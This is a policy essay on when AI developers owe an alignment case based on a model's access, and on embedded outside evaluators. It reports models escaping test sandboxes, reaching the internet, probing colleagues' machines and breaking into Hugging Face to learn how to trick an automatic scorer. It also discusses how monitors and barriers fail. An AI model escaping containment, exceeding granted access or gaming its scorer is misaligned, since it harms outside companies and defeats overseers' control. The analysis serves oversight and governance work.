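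Accidental changes in access are the hardest to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Any claim that relied on those models being offline was false from the start, and a list of approved access changes would not have revealed this.

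## When actual access differs from permitted access

The main weakness of access conditions is that they work only if the developer knows what a model can reach. That may be more than the developer has permitted, as when a mistake connected Anthropic's test models to the open internet. Access can also build up through many small grants, and a developer can describe it narrowly to avoid the duty. Engineers can widen it faster than anyone can write an alignment case, and outsiders can't see any of this. The most serious objection is that a capable model may obtain access nobody gave it, which happened at OpenAI at least twice in 2026.

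### Small grants and narrow descriptions

Staff may give an agent permissions one at a time, each too minor to meet an access condition. Together, these permissions can be dangerous. For example, if one team lets an agent read customer records and another team later lets it post bug reports on an outside website, the agent can publish the records.

A developer can solve part of this problem by comparing an agent's permissions with those it had at its last full assessment. Someone also has to consider what the permissions allow in combination. Having permissions expire unless renewed would help, because staff rarely have a reason to remove one that is causing no trouble. In August 2026, OpenAI was reducing "standing privileges" in its research environment, which are rights an account keeps even when it doesn't need them.

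An agent's permissions can also be too wide from the start. OpenAI describes a model in internal use that noticed a resource was missing and began exploring other machines belonging to the employee it worked for. It then tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI found no good reason for this behavior but judged it low in severity. The model's permissions already covered the employee's other machines, though its task probably didn't require access to them.

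A developer that wants to avoid making the case that its model is aligned could describe the model's access narrowly. It might list only the systems an agent was given for its task and leave out those the agent can reach through an employee's account. It might also call real work an evaluation. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", which gives the company much discretion.

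However, developers can describe capability narrowly too, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, and access leaves better records. A rule could require the developer to hand over the access settings, including which accounts an agent can use and what actions it can take in each. A reviewer could then decide whether the access was extensive without relying on the developer's description. This would address misleading descriptions, but not settings that fail to restrict the model.

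### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and left some of its usual safeguards off. The models had no direct internet access. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", with a network connection meant only for installing software packages.

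The models got out of the test environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and reached the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI didn't realize for about a week that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to evidence that its models were responsible, which it announced on July 21. It then shut down the prototype and encrypted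 it.

METR and Redwood Research, an independent research group, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer. Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood described this as misalignment aimed at a high score rather than a longer-term scheme. The agents' aim was petty, but nobody had intended it, and they broke into another company to pursue it.

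An access condition based on permissions would probably have exempted these models, because OpenAI had permitted them so little access. OpenAI had used similar reasoning to focus its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskiest because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The July test involved very capable models with supposedly little access, and the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

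### The internet access of September 20

Two months later, a research model crossed a similar boundary, with less serious results. OpenAI was training it on a search task using an offline copy of the web. On September 20 the model reached the live internet and a public chatbot service, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

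OpenAI already had a safety case. According to IANS, the case relied on the assumptions that the model had no way to reach the live internet and that OpenAI's monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was false. The monitors did detect the problem, but the run continued until OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days.

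The safety case didn't prevent the incident, but it made the right response clearer. OpenAI had written down that its argument depended on the model being offline, so once the model was online, the company knew the argument no longer held. A developer with only a general belief that its sandbox is secure can more easily treat an escape as a bug, fix it and carry on.

People can also give a model access by accident. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing contractor's configuration mistake connected the model to the internet (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A developer can catch many such mistakes by checking before each test that the environment is offline, but it shouldn't expect the model to stop when it finds an open connection. According to Fortune, Anthropic found that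 Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after it saw evidence that it was on the live internet.

### Counting what a model could reach

One remedy is to count both the access a model has been granted and everything it could reach from its current position. For the July test, if OpenAI had assumed that the models might get out of the test environment, it would have had to count at least part of its research infrastructure as reachable.

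Working out what a model can reach is difficult. A developer can have strong models try to break out, as OpenAI now does, but failed attempts don't prove that escape is impossible. The chance of an escape also rises with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. One agent trying once will almost certainly fail, but if 700 agents try once each, there is about an even chance that at least one gets out. The agents at OpenAI also shared what they learned, which would have improved their chances.

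A simpler approach is to assume that some barriers will fail. Since July, OpenAI has been building its research environment so that one compromised task or supporting service can't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. A rule could likewise count everything a model could reach if any single barrier failed as part of its access. Engineers could work this out from a map of the network, without predicting how the barrier would fail.

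This method would still underestimate what the strongest models can reach, since the July models got past more than one barrier. A developer could assume two or three failures, but the right number depends on how capable the model is. For a sufficiently capable model, the developer might have to count everything on the network. Reachable access therefore depends partly on capability, so a rule that counts it also requires measuring capability, which is difficult.

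In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the July attack, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try just as hard to find the remaining security holes. This is a good reason to examine a model's aims even when its permitted access is narrow.

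### Making the case before widening access

An engineer can grant a model new access in minutes, but Anthropic's pilot sabotage report took about six months. A rule therefore has to require the argument that the model is aligned before access widens. This is feasible because the developer controls the access settings and can wait to change them.

After the July attack, OpenAI showed that a company can hold back access on a large scale. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. In mid-August, many workloads involving its new Astra model were still on hold until they met the new security standard. OpenAI put safety and alignment work first in the queue.

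OpenAI was checking security in August rather than asking for an argument about the models' aims, but a developer could enforce an alignment case in the same way. The software that grants permissions could refuse any request that a current case doesn't cover. To avoid a six-month wait for each request, a case could cover a range of access, such as reading any code and editing any code outside the training system. Engineers could then grant permissions within that range immediately, and only a request outside it would need a new argument.

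Emergencies would need an exception. A company under attack may need its best model to help defend systems that the model has never touched. The exception could expire after a day or two, and someone outside the team could review how the company used it. Otherwise, the emergency permission could become another small grant that nobody removes.

Requiring a safety case before granting access also gives a hurried team a reason to write a superficial one. And it doesn't stop a model from gaining access by bypassing the permission system. OpenAI had a safety case before the September run, and the model still got online.

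### A capability threshold as a backstop

A developer can address some of the remaining risk by keeping a capability threshold above which it must make an alignment case, whatever access the model has. The 2026 incidents strengthen the argument for this threshold. Above some level of ability, a developer can no longer assume that a model will stay within the access it was given, so narrow permissions are no longer a good reason to exempt the model.

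This suggests basing the backstop on a model's ability to get past security controls, avoid monitoring or talk people into helping it. Skill at AI research is a less direct measure. A model could be very good at breaking out of a sandbox yet remain below Anthropic's automated research threshold because it falls well short of replacing the company's research staff.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework already has a backstop of this kind for models that reach the Critical level during development, though it requires safeguards instead of an alignment case. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and, without waiting for proof, required its strictest security for all work involving the model.

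OpenAI's new monitoring rules also depend on both a model's capability and its access to tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a stronger model, it monitors every use that involves tools, including uses outside training and evaluation. A two-threshold rule for alignment cases would similarly combine capability with access, by setting a lower capability threshold for models that have wide access.

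A backstop's threshold can still be set too high. The more capable prototype led the July attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI later released Sol to the public. OpenAI reached its judgment about Astra more than three weeks after the attack. A backstop that applied only to models OpenAI had judged Critical might therefore not have covered the models that got out in July.

Testing for this ability is also risky, because the developer removes a model's normal safeguards to find out the most it can do. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of this kind. A developer should therefore treat a new model as above the threshold from the start of the test, and relax the requirements only if the result allows it.

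### Letting outsiders in

None of these remedies helps much if the only people who can check a developer's account of what its model can access work for the developer. As Stix and colleagues point out, the most advanced systems are used first inside the companies that build them. This makes any rule about internal models hard to enforce, but a rule based on access is harder for outsiders to check than one based on capability. A tester outside the company can estimate a model's ability by giving it tasks through an ordinary connection, but can't learn from this which of the company's systems the model can edit.

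Outside testing has usually happened shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, for example on whether monitors cover every place where the company uses it.

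*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., September 2026), by a group led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to check those controls. It recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, usually on site, with access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

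The evaluators would examine at least three areas. First, they would check whether monitors cover what agents do and whether people respond to warnings. Second, they would check what restrictions the company places on its agents and whether the agents can get around them. Third, they would test whether models remain aligned throughout their lifecycle. The second area matters most for an access condition because it compares permitted access with actual access.

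Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see as much as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company would have to give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing any further request. Assessments would run continuously, and a serious incident or an important change would lead to a targeted investigation. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the report would disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body.

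Under the proposal, evaluators on site may see trade secrets, and companies may fear that the evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or unlawful. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they work for a competitor. These measures make sense, but close supervision could discourage employees from speaking freely.

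Two earlier visits show what evaluators can do with limited access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack. OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, although it had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. They couldn't question the main model or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, including one that had taken part in the attack. Axios reports that they don't believe that agent deceived them but can't confirm this.

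According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, trying to reproduce the behavior, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

### OpenAI's pilot

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, these include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but it needs a limit so that the company can't postpone bad news indefinitely.

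On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
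|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems, behavior that monitors flagged, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help monitor and correct it | The internal workings of models |
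| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests, past records and safety case documents |

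OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to have METR test its monitors again. The visits are fairly short. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

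OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the two reports Apollo will publish, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that an agent had more access than the documents showed, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

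Transluce controls the content of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other information that isn't public. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seriously limits its use for checking access, because internal models may have the widest access and an internal-only prototype led the July attack. The complete version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire plans to publish findings as it goes, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

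Several researchers think the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on OpenAI's approved list, but if one of those employees contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

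EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might now fail to show whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

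The pilot concentrates on alignment and monitoring. As OpenAI and the assessors describe it, nobody's main task is to check what OpenAI's internal agents are permitted to do and whether they can get around those limits. Apollo's review of internal use may uncover some of these problems, but it focuses on attempts at subversion, and an agent can have far too much access without ever misusing it. An evaluator could check this with fairly modest powers. It would need to read the live permission settings, compare them with the access described in the alignment case, and try to reach systems that are supposed to be off limits under that case.
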